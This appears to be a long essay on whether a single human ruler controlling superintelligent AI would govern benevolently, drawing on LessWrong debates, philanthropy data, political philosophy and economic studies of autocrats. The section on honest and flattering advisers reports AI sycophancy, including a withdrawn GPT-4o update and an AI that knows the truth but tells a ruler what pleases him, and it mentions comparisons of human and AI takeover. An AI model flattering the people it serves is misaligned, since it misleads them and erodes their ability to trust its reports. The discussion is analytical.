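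### Fnargl without miners

Suppose Fnargl buys machines that find and dig gold better than any human being. He no longer has any reason to keep people healthy or at peace. He doesn't hate them and gains nothing by torturing them, but he will dig up a city if there is gold under it. Because he wants only gold, he may never go to a farming valley that has none, and a great many people might survive him. A ruler who wanted as much computing power as possible would be more dangerous, because he would want land and energy, which people need wherever they live.

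Yarvin acknowledged this difficulty in a later post, *The Dire Problem and the Virtual Option*, which Alexander quotes at length. Yarvin imagines a king of California who runs the state for profit and finds that millions of his subjects cost more than they produce. Shooting them would raise the value of the state, "often by a cool million per neck", and the king could also sell their organs.

Yarvin argues that the king would be restrained by his promise to protect his subjects, his need for a reputation for keeping to the law, and the will of God, which he is supposed to carry out. The king could create jobs for people who couldn't find work, for example by paving the roads with brick to employ more bricklayers. Others could become the wards of a company or a private patron, which Yarvin admits would reinvent slavery. Anyone left over could choose to live shut away, perhaps sealed in a pod,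 with a rich virtual life.

Alexander answers that a king who makes the laws can pass one that allows the shootings, and that a king who rules without consent has no need to promise anything. He accuses Yarvin of bringing popular consent back just where the theory needs it. A king who cared only about the value of his state would also reject the later proposals, because brick roads cost more than asphalt and pods need staff and electricity. Yarvin says that his king wants a dignified society more than maximum production. Such a king might well spare his subjects, but he would do so because he was good, and the argument was supposed to work for a selfish ruler. Yarvin also acknowledges that as technology improves, the people who cost more than they produce could become the majority, or everyone.

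Part of the argument holds even when subjects' work and support are worth nothing to the ruler. A selfish ruler would still have no reason to terrorise people who can't threaten him, and little reason to enslave them. Olson remarks that hunter-gatherers had little or no incentive to keep slaves, because a captive couldn't produce enough beyond his own food to cover the cost of guarding him. The salmon-fishing villages of the Pacific Northwest, which produced far more than they needed to survive, did keep slaves. But a ruler who has no use for people's work could still take their land.

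The argument doesn't protect people from neglect, because it gave the ruler a reason to look after them only while he profited from them. It also loses its force against cruelty. A cruel king who lived off his farmers lost income whenever he killed one, but he would lose nothing if machines did their work. Keeping people alive might cost a very rich ruler so little that even slight goodwill would be enough to make him do it, but we can't infer from his self-interest whether he would have any.

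If praise from machines didn't satisfy him, he might also have a selfish reason to keep some people alive and perhaps contented, because they could give him the status that Price and Van Vugt think leaders seek. But a court of a few thousand could supply all the praise he wanted, and that reason wouldn't extend to anyone outside it.

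## The view that security and plenty would make rulers kinder

If slight goodwill is enough to make a very rich ruler keep his subjects alive, it matters a great deal how many people have that much. Seth Herd, who argued against cousin_it in the August 2026 debate on LessWrong, thinks nearly everyone does. He also thinks that a ruler who could never lose power would become a better person the longer he held it, since he believes that competing for power tends to corrupt people but that secure power "probably purifies".

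His argument goes like this:

1. Most people wish others more good than ill.
2. Rulers have mistreated people mainly out of fear, out of greed, or because they believed things that were false.
3. A ruler with secure power and a loyal superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task) would have nothing to fear and no need to take from others, and he could learn the truth by asking.
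4. He would therefore act on his goodwill.
5. Over decades or centuries of safety and reflection, his character would improve as well.

### Fear, greed and bad information

Herd calls people "basically good" if their kind wishes towards others outweigh their cruel ones. He thinks the vast majority of people meet this definition, including most psychopaths, and guesses that fewer than one person in a hundred is sadistic towards people in general. He accepts that sadists are more common among the powerful. He cites as evidence of goodwill that powerful people usually care for their children and pets and try to do some charitable work. But affection for one's own circle is weak evidence of how one would treat strangers. Leopold II, for example, was good to the Belgians but brutal to the Congolese.

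Many monarchs had reason to fear losing power, since they and their families could expect death or torture if they fell. As examples of greed, Herd cites Leopold's rubber, the land that the United States took from Native Americans, and the last period of serfdom in Russia. He says that Russian nobles mistreated their serfs for money and seldom for pleasure, and that some of the worst abuse came from nobles who faced ruin. (He says that everything he knows about the period came from asking two AI models.) But the example also gives a reason to doubt that plenty would make rulers kinder. By Herd's own account, the nobles could have eased the serfs' burden by giving up relatively little comfort, and they still didn't do it. Rulers with as little goodwill would be kind only if they had to give up very little.

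People have also died because rulers had bad information. A Soviet regional party chief promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that his region couldn't keep producing, and later killed himself in disgrace. Mao had the Chinese kill sparrows to protect the grain, though sparrows also ate the insects that damaged it. Herd estimates that under dictatorships bad management has caused at least ten times as many deaths through famine as malice has. That ratio depends heavily on how one counts deaths that a ruler foresaw and accepted, since a ruler who keeps exporting grain when he knows that people are starving doesn't lack information.

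A truthful adviser might have stopped some persecutors, such as those who killed Jews in the fourteenth century for supposedly poisoning wells. But an adviser can't look up a fact that would refute a ruler's belief that everyone ought to live in a certain way.

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson makes a similar point about people with much worse characters. He suspects that anyone who seized the world would be self-obsessed and high in the "dark triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Such people often harm others for personal gain. Davidson raises the possibility that a world leader with advanced technology and more than enough of everything might behave better once his power was safe, because he would have less to gain from doing harm. But he notes that people also do evil out of sadism or revenge, and on balance he leans towards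 thinking a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover.

Of those two motives, revenge may be the more common danger. A man who has fought his way to power has made enemies, and he needn't be unusually cruel to want to punish them. Herd doubts that anyone could hold a grudge for centuries, but a ruler could punish most of his enemies within his first week in power.

### What Herd's estimates cover

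Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 per cent if one powerful person controls a superintelligence for as long as he likes. He puts the chance of a very bad outcome at 1 to 10 per cent, mostly because the person in control might be truly horrible. Herd bases these figures on personal judgement, without data or a model, and calls them far too uncertain to bet the future on. He would prefer that nobody built such AI until people understood it better.

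Herd's estimates also concern the chance of a good outcome, rather than the chance of tyranny. Herd counts an outcome as good if the people living in it, and thoughtful people today, would on the whole approve of it. That includes a world locked into the ruler's traditional values, as long as everyone is happy. If the ruler wants adulation, or interferes with people and cultural trends he dislikes, Herd considers this a minor drawback in what would otherwise be a utopia. Some of these worlds would be tyrannies, because the ruler would sacrifice his subjects' freedom to get what he wanted, so someone could accept Herd's 90 per cent and still think tyranny fairly likely.

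Herd is mostly estimating where things would settle in the end. He concedes that the period before that could be rough and might last years, decades or even centuries. If a ruler were vengeful for thirty years and wise for the next thousand, Herd would call the outcome good, but many of the people alive when the ruler took power would die before he became wise.

### Whether cheap generosity would be enough

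In the fourth step, the ruler acts on his goodwill because he gives up almost nothing by doing so. He would only have to tell his machines to make everyone rich. Herd says that ordinary people give little to strangers but few give nothing, and that even a small share of the wealth of someone who owned everything would be a large amount.

Billionaires can afford generosity more easily than anyone else. Yet America's 400 richest people have given away just 4 per cent of their wealth, according to a September 2026 Forbes count linked in *George Soros named worlds most generous billionaire* (Mark, 2026). Their wealth had grown by 21 per cent, or $1.4 trillion, in a year. The share given away was 4.6 per cent in the previous year's count, which Graphic Online reprinted, and 5 per cent the year before that. The total they had given rose by $32 billion between those two earlier counts, but their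 wealth rose faster. Three-quarters of them had given less than 5 per cent of their wealth, 40 per cent had given less than 1 per cent, and several admitted that they had given nothing.

Billionaires differ enormously in how much they give away. *George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge* (Lake, 2026) reports an estimate that Soros has given away 76 per cent of his fortune. Elon Musk had moved about 1 per cent of his $839 billion to his own foundations, according to Forbes' *Reranking The World's Billionaires By Wealth*, but only 0.06 per cent had reached people in need. Among 400 billionaires, the generous ones partly make up for the rest, but the subjects of a single ruler would depend on how generous that one person was.

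Great wealth doesn't seem to make people give away a larger share of it. The very rich could give far more than other people without noticing, but figures from the economist Gabriel Zucman, cited in Fox Business' *How much do billionaires donate to charity?*, show that they give about the same share. The 20 richest Americans, leaving out Bill Gates and Warren Buffett, gave about 0.3 per cent of their wealth in 2018. Giving by all Americans who itemised it on their tax returns came to 0.33 per cent of household wealth in 2017.

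Some billionaires don't notice what they give away. MacKenzie Scott has donated $26 billion and is still worth more than $35 billion, as Lake reports in *The MacKenzie Scott paradox* (2026). Buffett once said that he had "never given up a meal, a movie, a vacation trip". Fowler (2026), in *The Myth of the Generous Billionaire*, quotes the remark as a criticism, but it also supports Herd, since it shows someone giving away billions because he lost no comfort by doing so. Fowler's other complaint is more worrying. Most of Buffett's fortune is going to foundations that his children run, so the family controls the money until it decides who gets it. A ruler who set resources aside for his subjects could likewise keep control of those resources and stop the payments whenever he liked.

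Even people who publicly promise to be generous often put it off. In 2010 Buffett, Gates and Melinda French Gates started the Giving Pledge, a public promise by billionaires to give away at least half their wealth during their lives or in their wills. Fortune (2025) reports that by 2025 only one couple of the 2010 signers still living had given away half, and only eight of the 22 American signers who had died had met the pledge before death. Many of the others may still keep the promise in their wills. But an unconstrained ruler with superhuman medicine might live for centuries, and Herd's argument assumes a very long reign. Such a ruler may keep planning to be generous later and never do it.

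The law also affects how much the rich give. *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026) examined the 144 private American foundations with more than a billion dollars each. The law requires them to pay out 5 per cent a year. In 2024 the median foundation paid out 5.1 per cent, although foundations' investments earned about 12 per cent that year. The median would probably not be so close to the legal minimum if goodwill alone determined how much foundations paid, and a ruler who answers to nobody would have no such minimum to meet.

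None of this refutes Herd, whose argument requires only that a tiny share be enough. Suppose a ruler owns the world's whole economy and each year gives away 1 per cent of what it produces, divided equally among everyone. At the economy's present size, everyone would live on a hundredth of today's average income, and most people would starve. If machines had made the economy a hundred times larger, everyone would have today's average. To provide that same income, the economy would have to grow 25-fold if the ruler gave away 4 per cent, and about 1,700-fold at 0.06 per cent. Forbes's percentages describe lifetime gifts out of a fortune, so they give only a sense of scale. Such growth sounds absurd on a single planet in the near future, but less so if self-copying machines could spread through the solar system and beyond.

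cousin_it doesn't believe that the growth would reach ordinary people. Competition can burn up any amount of resources, he argues, and someone who declines to burn them will lose to someone who doesn't. He expects "competition at the top and impoverishment at the bottom". Herd answers that a period of intense competition would probably be short, and that even 1 per cent of a fast-growing economy would give people more than they have ever had. For a ruler without rivals, cousin_it's objection mostly falls away, and he grants that one powerful and benevolent agent might hand out plenty to everyone. The word "benevolent" is carrying a lot there. He also points out that rich societies leave people homeless when preventing it would be easy, which suggests that something being cheap isn't enough to get it done.

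Whether a richer ruler would give more also depends on what else he wants. If he wants houses and good dinners, he will eventually have so many that another billion does nothing for him, and he may as well give it away. Herd has this in mind when he asks how many galaxies one person can enjoy alone. But suppose the ruler wants as many monuments as possible, or as much computing power. He will spend on his subjects until he would rather put the next dollar into the project. If he never tires of the project, he will reach that point at the same level of spending however rich he gets, and all his new wealth will go into the project. Olson's autocrats, who always wanted more armies and territory, were more like this second ruler.

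Land is a further problem. A thousandth of the galaxy would be ample for everyone alive, but people need nearly all the farmland they now use, whatever share of the ruler's total wealth it makes up. Until his machines can get what they need somewhere else, a ruler in a hurry would have to give up something he wanted to leave people that land, and the Russian nobles did badly in that situation.

### Honest and flattering advisers

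Herd's ruler needs an adviser who tells him the truth, while cousin_it expects rulers to want a yes-man AI. As a recent example, cousin_it cites the US government's demand that Anthropic's AI not restrict it. But a ruler can want an AI that obeys without wanting one that lies. A general can carry out every order and still report honestly that the war is going badly, and a ruler who cares about winning has good reason to want such a general.

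AI models tend to tell people what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, within days of its release because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback from users. Nobody had asked for flattery, but people had rewarded the answers they liked, and training had made such answers more common.

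Herd agrees that current models are highly sycophantic and expects near-future models to be as well, because the problem comes from how companies train AI to be useful. He thinks it will fade, because an AI that can devise winning strategies and new inventions has to be very good at telling truth from fantasy. He therefore finds it hard to imagine a superintelligence that flatters people without knowing it. The ruler would have to ask for flattery, and he would remember asking. Herd thinks the sort of person who seizes power is unlikely to be weak enough to deceive himself on purpose.

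This argument deals with an AI that believes its own flattery, but not with one that knows the truth and says something more pleasant, as courtiers often have. If a ruler keeps praising the answers he enjoys and his engineers keep training the system to please him, he could end up with a brilliant flatterer without ever ordering one. Herd concedes in a footnote that leaders tend to collect sycophants and drop people who raise painful questions, and that this tendency will lead them to tell their AI to be sycophantic too.

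Some rulers have punished people for telling them the truth. In 1959 Peng Dehuai, China's defence minister, wrote to Mao criticising the Great Leap Forward, the campaign that caused the famine. Mao dismissed him, and the famine continued. Mao may have acted partly out of fear for his position, and a secure ruler would have less to fear from critics, but his pride was also at stake.

Psychologists have tested whether power makes people listen less. See, Morrison and colleagues (2011), in *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, asked 254 adults to guess how much money was in three jars of coins. Some then wrote about a time when they had power over others, some about a time when they lacked it, and some about what they had eaten recently. Next they saw another person's guesses, which were in fact the right answers to the nearest dollar, and could change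 their own. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

Someone who first guessed $20, saw a guess of $30 and changed to $22 would score 0.2. People who had written about having power scored 0.19 on average, compared with 0.28 for those who had written about lacking it and 0.26 for those who had written about meals. They were also more confident in their first guesses, which were no more accurate than anyone else's. In a further experiment with 126 students, where the advice came from earlier participants and was sometimes wrong, the students who had recalled having power gave less accurate final answers.

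Two minutes of writing about power is very different from ruling the world, and the effect was modest. The coin-jar experiment also gives Herd some support. The adviser's perceived accuracy predicted people's use of advice more than twice as strongly as power did. A ruler whose AI had been right about everything for years would have far more reason to listen than someone looking at a stranger's guess about coins. He might well trust it about engineering and medicine. It is less clear that he would trust it when it told him that his favourite policy was cruel, since he couldn't check that answer the way he could check a coin count.

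How people think about their power also matters. *Whether Power Holders Construe Their Power as Responsibility or Opportunity* (De Wit, Scheepers and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with 217 people in Chile and the Netherlands who had authority over others at work. Participants estimated three prices, such as the cost of a luxury holiday, and then saw an expert's estimates. Those who had first recalled a time when their power felt like a responsibility took more of the expert's advice than those who had recalled it as an opportunity, by 0.43 of a standard deviation. The researchers prompted the feeling of responsibility by mentioning other people's expectations and how one's decisions affect them. An unconstrained ruler's decisions would affect everyone, but he wouldn't have to meet anyone's expectations.

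Even an honest adviser can make a person overconfident. In the experiments in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, when a good adviser largely agreed with what people already thought, the advice made them much more confident but barely changed their accuracy. If a ruler was right about many things, a superintelligence would often tell him so, and he might grow more confident in his other views too.

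### How a ruler might change over a long reign

Herd thinks people change over their lives much more than they expect, and that their circumstances cause much of the change. He imagines a ruler who makes everyone celebrate Samday each week and Samfest each year, perhaps for a thousand years. But the ruler would rather be a great hero than a great villain if both were equally easy, and when he hears people call him a tyrant, a child and a buffoon, he asks his AI whether they have a point. Herd expects most people who reflected like this to end up close to "libertarian utilitarianism", meaning they would leave others free and want them to be as well off as possible, while keeping plenty for themselves.

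The ruler hears his critics only if he lets them speak. Herd thinks a basically good person probably would let them, so Herd is relying on the ruler's starting character to create the conditions that improve it. By "purify" Herd means only that reflection makes a person's beliefs and values fit together better. He writes that this is very good if those beliefs and values were good on the whole, and very bad if they weren't. A ruler who was slightly more fanatical than kind might become thoroughly fanatical through reflection.

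One commenter on LessWrong answered that comfort breeds complacency. People usually make moral progress through hard work and unpleasant feelings, which they mostly face out of necessity or bad luck. Someone who can have any amusement he likes may never be discontented enough to examine himself. The commenter compared the ruler to a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for from an AI and faces no difficulty unless he requests it. Few people would expect that child to grow into the best version of himself.

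The commenter also questioned whether a longer reign makes a ruler more likely to seek wisdom. Suppose that each year a ruler has a 1 per cent chance of asking his AI to help him become wiser. Over 200 years he has about an 87 per cent chance of asking at least once. But he might first ask for something that stops him from ever seeking wisdom, such as a change to his own mind that leaves him perfectly content with his faith. If the chance of that is 3 per cent a year, he has only about a one-in-four chance of asking for wisdom first, and a longer reign doesn't improve the odds. Herd replies in effect that a ruler wouldn't make a change he couldn't undo, because it would mean giving up freedom. But people make such changes without thinking of them as giving up freedom.

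The AI would influence where the ruler's reflections led. It might keep pointing out contradictions in what he said, and he might become a utilitarian. If it had been trained differently, it could tell him truthfully that he would feel more fulfilled if he studied Confucianism, Christianity or Scientology. The commenter thought that Herd had treated one possible result of reflection, his own, as the natural one.

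Another reader pointed out that many people today are physically safe but still worry constantly about what others think of them, and a ruler with the same worry might want to control opinion. Herd agreed that this was a real concern but thought it a much milder pressure than the fear of torture. He argued that the simplest way to win people's good opinion is to give them what they want. The ruler could also have his AI find a way to make everyone admire him. Herd said this "doesn't need to be very harmful in itself", though people who value being able to think badly of their rulers will disagree.

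When commenters pressed him, Herd restated his argument without the growth step. He wrote that he didn't expect anyone to change their values, and that a ruler needn't care about being consistent or correct. The ruler only has to want people's happiness slightly more than their suffering, and tell the AI to make their lives better. This is hard to reconcile with Herd's essay, which says that a ruler's values on taking power are unlikely to determine the long-term outcome. But the new argument is simpler and avoids most of the objections about comfort and self-deception. It also makes the ruler's starting character matter much more, because it gives no reason to expect a bad ruler to improve.

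## The view that a good ruler does more good without checks

Believers in the benevolent dictator hold that checks would only hinder a ruler who starts out good and wants his subjects to do well. This claim is about what a good ruler could achieve, so its truth doesn't depend on how many good rulers there are. To give a reason to expect good government, believers must also explain how the ruler would know what to do, why he would keep wanting to do it, and who would succeed him.

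### Philosopher-kings

In *The Republic*, Socrates says that cities will have no rest from their troubles until philosophers become kings or kings take up philosophy. He compares a city to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm without having learned navigation and call the one true navigator a useless stargazer.

Plato argued more directly against checks in *Statesman*, a later dialogue. Its main speaker says that we call a doctor good because his patients get better, whether or not they agreed to the treatment and whether or not he followed a textbook. If a doctor left written instructions before a journey and came home early to find the patient's condition changed, it would be absurd for him to stick to what he wrote. Laws are like those instructions because no general rule fits every case, so a ruler who truly understood government would do better without laws.

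The knowledge this requires takes decades to acquire. Socrates's rulers spend ten years on mathematics, five on philosophical argument and fifteen in junior posts before they govern at the age of fifty. To keep them honest, he also requires them to own almost nothing, live together like soldiers in a camp and have no families of their own. They govern out of duty and would rather be doing philosophy, which Socrates considers an advantage because he thinks the people keenest to rule do it worst. Someone who seized a state with robots would not have been reluctant to rule, and nobody could make an unconstrained ruler keep to the limits on property and family.

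Socrates's rulers choose and train their successors, and they arrange who has children with whom. His ideal city declines when the rulers miscalculate the right time for breeding and unworthy children grow up to take office. In *Statesman*, the speaker concedes that cities don't produce a natural king as a hive produces a queen bee, so people have to make do with written laws.

### Enlightened absolutism

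In the eighteenth century several European monarchs tried to reform their countries from above. The French official Le Mercier de la Rivière published a theory supporting this approach in 1767. He thought the laws of economics were as evident as those of geometry, and he called Euclid a true despot because a vote cannot overturn a proof. He argued that a single ruler could put such laws into effect, while an assembly would bargain over them. He wanted a hereditary king who owned a share of whatever the land produced, so that the king would grow rich only if the nation did. He therefore relied on the king's self-interest, much as Olson later did with his stationary bandit. Frederick the Great appealed to duty instead and called himself the first servant of the state.

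Joseph II, who ruled the Habsburg lands alone from 1780 to 1790, had both the zeal and the power the theory called for. Within two years he granted toleration to Protestants and Orthodox Christians and ended personal serfdom in Bohemia. Landowners dominated the provincial assemblies and would hardly have voted to end serfdom, so his reign is good evidence that checks can protect injustice. But he also made German the language of government in Hungary and ordered his subjects to bury their dead in sacks, released through the trapdoor of a coffin that the parish could reuse.

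People protested so strongly about the coffins that Joseph withdrew the order within months. By 1790 the Austrian Netherlands had rebelled and Hungary was close to it, and on his deathbed he cancelled most of his Hungarian reforms. His successor dropped his plan to replace peasants' labour dues with a money payment, and the dues lasted until 1848. With an obedient robot army, Joseph could have freed the peasants from their labour dues half a century earlier, but he could also have enforced the coffin order despite the protests.

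### Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore

The modern defence of the benevolent dictator draws heavily on Singapore, where Lee Kuan Yew was prime minister from 1959 to 1990. Lee argued that a developing country needs discipline more than democracy. In 1987 he said that Singapore would not have progressed if his government hadn't intervened in very personal matters, including who people's neighbours were, what language they used and how they spat. "We decide what is right," he said. "Never mind what the people think." Amartya Sen named the general argument the "Lee thesis" (Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple, 2025, *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?*). On this view, a government that doesn't have to please voters can accept hardship now for gains that come much later.

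Lee trusted the judgement of a small, highly educated elite, which his party picked out early and tested in office. He didn't rely on their virtue alone, so he gave investigators wide powers against corruption and argued for paying ministers about as much as leading professionals earned. He also took succession seriously and handed over to Goh Chok Tong in 1990, but he stayed in the cabinet until 2011, by which time his son was prime minister.

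Lee's rule seriously harmed some of his opponents. In 1963 the authorities detained more than a hundred opponents and activists without trial, and a former opposition member of parliament, Chia Thye Poh, spent 23 years in detention from 1966. Whether this was tyrannical depends on whether Lee was protecting the country, as he said, or his own position, and the people he ruled had no independent way to find out.

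### Mill's good despot

In the third chapter of *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill rejected the common saying that despotic monarchy would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. He supposed that one could be, and still denied that despotism would be best.

Mill began by arguing that even a good despot would need accurate reports on every branch of government in every district, and would have to find enough honest and able people to run it all. He doubted that anyone could do this, but supposed for the sake of argument that someone could. The country would then have one man of "superhuman mental activity" managing the affairs of "a mentally passive people". A superintelligence might give the despot the abilities Mill thought he would lack, but it would also leave his subjects even less to do.

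Mill thought people develop their judgement by using it on things that matter. A few scholars will think for the love of it, but most people need to expect that their thinking will have a practical result. If ordinary people decide nothing, they will stop trying to understand public affairs. Their sympathies will narrow too, because someone who can do nothing for his country soon stops caring about it. Mill concluded that in an advanced country a good despotism does more harm than a bad one, because it saps people's energy more. His example was that the mild rule of Augustus prepared the Romans to put up with Tiberius.

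A good despot might try to avoid this by allowing a free press and local councils. Mill replied that public opinion would then form and sooner or later oppose him. He would become a constitutional king if he gave way, and Mill expected him to lose in the end if he kept refusing. An unconstrained ruler would not lose, so he could let everyone argue freely and ignore them for ever, and they would gradually learn that their arguments made no difference.

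Mill supported his argument with historical examples rather than measurements, and Singapore doesn't fit it very well. Under Lee its people became far better educated and built a modern economy, so people can be passive in politics without being passive in everything. But they had work that others depended on, and the subjects of a fully automated state might not. Mill also allowed despotism as a temporary measure and for peoples he considered uncivilised, including the Indians whom his employer, the East India Company, had governed. His objection is a serious reason not to want even a kind dictator, but the despot he describes isn't a tyrant, so the argument doesn't support the motive premise.

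### How often autocrats bring growth

Lee and his admirers mostly defended his rule by its results, and economists have tried to measure how often autocrats get such results. Easterly (2011), in *Benevolent Autocrats*, shows how easily the famous cases mislead people. Ten developing countries in his data grew by more than 4 per cent a year per person between 1960 and 2008, and nine of them were autocracies. Those nine were about one in ten of the 89 autocracies in the data. Another ten were big failures, where income per person shrank by more than half a per cent a year, and the other seventy were neither. The successes also got more press coverage, with the *New York Times* running on average about 42,000 articles mentioning each successful autocracy over the period and about 5,700 mentioning each failed one.

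We can't tell from these counts whether the rulers caused the growth. A slump can bring a ruler down and may then wrongly seem to be his fault. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying 57 national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents between 1945 and 2000. The state of the economy doesn't determine when such deaths happen, so if growth changes unusually much after them, the change of leader is probably the reason.

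They compared growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after. Some of the changes were dramatic. China had grown by 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and grew by 5.9 per cent afterwards. Mozambique's economy had shrunk by 7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel, who died in a plane crash, and then grew by 2.4 per cent a year. To find out whether leaders mattered in general, Jones and Olken calculated *J*, the typical squared change in growth after a death divided by what ordinary ups and downs would produce. If leaders made no difference, *J* would be 1. From *J* they estimated how much a country gains from a leader who is one standard deviation better than average:

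gain in yearly growth = *s* × √((*J* − 1) ÷ *T*)

Here *s* is the normal year-to-year variation in growth, about 6 percentage points, and *T* is the number of years counted on each side of the death, which is five. *J* was 1.31 for all leaders, which gives a gain of about 1.5 percentage points a year. It was 1.62 for autocrats, which gives 2.1 points, and 1.00 for democratic leaders, which gives no gain. The effect was especially strong among autocrats who ruled without political parties, though there were only nine of them.

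Believers in the benevolent dictator are right that a ruler with fewer checks can make more difference, but that difference can be for better or worse. On average, growth hardly changed when a leader died, because the countries that did better roughly cancelled out those that did worse. Jones and Olken also looked for signs that power corrupts, as Acton claimed. If rulers governed worse the longer they held office, growth should tend to recover more when a long-serving one died. They found no such pattern, although a ruler can become crueller without harming the economy.

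The effects they found also seem to fade. Easterly calculated from their data that about 65 per cent of the gap between a country's growth and the world average in the first five years after a leader's death disappeared in the next five. He says a success as large as Lee's requires growth 3 to 4 percentage points above the world average for decades, so a change of ruler doesn't explain much of it.

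### Which rulers deserve the credit

Even if rulers matter, it is very hard to say which ones were good for growth. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, borrowed a method that education researchers use to judge teachers by their pupils' test scores. They first measured each country's growth against its region's growth in the same year, and then estimated each leader's contribution:

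contribution = *a* × (growth under this leader − *b* × growth under the country's other leaders)

Both *a* and *b* lie between 0 and 1. The number *b* is higher when the other leaders' record is a good guide to how the country does regardless of who is in charge. The number *a* is low when a leader served briefly or the economy was volatile, because good figures may then be due to luck.

Singapore's GDP per person grew by 6.3 per cent a year under Lee, and Easterly and Pennings credit him with 2.1 percentage points of that. But they couldn't tell whether the contribution was different from zero for 602 of the 646 leaders they assessed. Those 602 include Deng Xiaoping, whom many people credit with China's boom. China's growth was volatile, and it was also high under most of its other leaders. In simulations where the true answers were known, judging leaders by average growth during their time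 in office produced errors more than twice as large as assuming that all leaders were equally good.

Leaders of established democracies made up 27 per cent of the sample but 11 of the 26 leaders with a clearly positive effect. Seretse Khama of Botswana scored highest. Botswana did not meet the study's strict definition of an established democracy, but Khama's party won regular contested elections, so he is a poor example of what a ruler can do without checks.

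Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, asked whether good autocrats appear more often than they would by chance. Using data on 133 countries from 1858 to 2010, they tested whether growth under each autocrat was clearly above or below average. If rulers made no difference, about 2.5 per cent would still pass each test by chance. They found that 3.3 per cent of autocrats had clearly above-average growth, which is too close to 2.5 to distinguish from chance, while 6.8 per cent had clearly below-average growth. The countries of the apparently good autocrats had been growing about as fast before those autocrats took over, whereas growth slowed when the bad ones took over.

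Many real effects are hard to detect in noisy figures, so the 3.3 per cent isn't an estimate of how many autocrats are good for growth. But noise obscures bad effects too, so the gap between the two results is informative, though some of it may come from wars and other misfortunes that rulers didn't cause.

Official figures probably make autocrats look better than they were. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared governments' growth figures with satellite measurements of light at night, which increases as economies grow and is hard for governments to fake. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 per cent, so true growth of 4 per cent would be reported as 5.4 per cent. Democratic governments have also overstated growth,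 and Chan and co-authors found that their support among voters tended to rise afterwards.

False figures can mislead the ruler too. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary of Martinez's work mentions the Soviet census of 1937, whose organisers were executed because the results were unwelcome. The executions gave their successors a reason to report more favourable figures.

Easterly wrote in 2011 that economists had found no robust difference in average growth between autocracies and democracies. More recent work favours democracy. Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and James Robinson used the fact that democracy often spreads through a region in waves. A country in such a wave may become democratic for reasons unrelated to its own economy, which makes it easier to separate the effect of democracy from its causes. Rizio and Skali report that the four found democracy raised yearly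 growth per person by roughly 1 to 1.7 percentage points.

Not all autocracies have worse economic growth than democracies. In *The Personalist Penalty*, Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025) extended the method of Acemoglu and his colleagues and separated autocracies with working institutions from personalist ones, where one person or a small elite holds power. They compared growth using eight sets of growth figures and eight ways of classifying autocracies. Whenever autocracies did worse than democracies, the personalist regimes accounted for the difference, and the growth of the others was statistically indistinguishable from that of democracies. This is evidence against the view that a ruler does best without checks, since the autocracies with the fewest checks on one person had the worst growth.

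An unconstrained ruler might not do equally badly. Blattman and colleagues trace the poor results to some combination of low private investment, poor public services and conflict. A ruler with machines of his own wouldn't need private investors, and nobody could fight him, but he could still neglect public services.

### Growth without goodwill

Even a ruler who did cause growth may not have cared about his subjects. Olson's bandit wants a larger harvest because he taxes it. Rizio and Skali acknowledge that growth figures don't show whether a ruler wishes people well or only profits from their prosperity, so they treat their count of successful autocrats as an upper limit on the number of benevolent ones.

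Some autocrats also govern well because other people can remove them. *Making Autocracy Work* (Besley and Kudamatsu, 2007) models a ruler who depends on a group of powerful supporters. If the group can replace him without losing its own position, it can remove him for performing badly, which gives him a reason to perform well. If its members would lose power with him, they have to put up with him even when he performs badly.

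Lee had a great deal of power, but he was far from unconstrained. His party controlled the press tightly and its leaders sued opponents for defamation, but it still had to win elections. In 1984 Lee's government introduced a scheme that gave children of mothers with university degrees priority in school admissions, because he wanted educated women to have more children and believed that intelligence was largely inherited. That year his party's share of the vote fell from 78 to 65 per cent, and the government soon dropped the scheme, which a ruler who did not need public support could have kept.

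Singaporeans could also leave, and English-speaking professionals had good prospects in Australia or Canada. The economy depended on foreign manufacturers, who could have built their factories elsewhere if officials had demanded bribes or courts had ignored contracts. Lee may have wanted honest courts and good schools for his people's sake. But he needed them regardless, so his record can't show how he would have governed if he hadn't needed them.

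To get better evidence of rulers' motives, Millemaci and colleagues looked beyond growth. They reasoned that a selfish ruler may want a productive economy but has less reason to care about health, education and other things that benefit people over the long run. They combined several indicators of these benefits into a "long-term benevolence" score for more than 100 countries between 1960 and 2019. If some autocrats were unusually benevolent, autocracies should be overrepresented among the highest scores as well as the lowest, as they are for growth.

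At every threshold score, the share of democracies that reached it was at least as large as the share of autocracies. After adjusting for other differences between countries, Millemaci and colleagues found that democracies scored more than 0.85 standard deviations higher in every decade. They conclude that fast growth under autocrats probably comes mostly from regimes pursuing their own interests. Singapore is an exception, with one of the highest scores outside the club of rich countries.

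The score measures what governments achieved, so a kind ruler of a badly run state might score poorly. All these autocrats also had to hold on to power, which took money and attention that a secure ruler could give to schools. The result is therefore good evidence that benevolent autocrats have been uncommon, but weaker evidence about how people would rule if they had nothing to fear. It also allows for exceptions, which are all that the case for a good ruler strictly needs.

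### The problem of the successor

Even a ruler who governs well without checks eventually dies, and the next one may govern badly. Many historians admire the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, but he left the empire to his son Commodus, whom hardly any of them admire. The philosopher Denis Diderot, who had been a guest of Catherine the Great, argued in the 1770s that a just and enlightened despot is dangerous because his goodness gets people into the habit of obeying without question, and they go on obeying his successor, however wicked or stupid. Diderot thought that two or three such reigns in a row would be among the worst things that could happen to a free nation.

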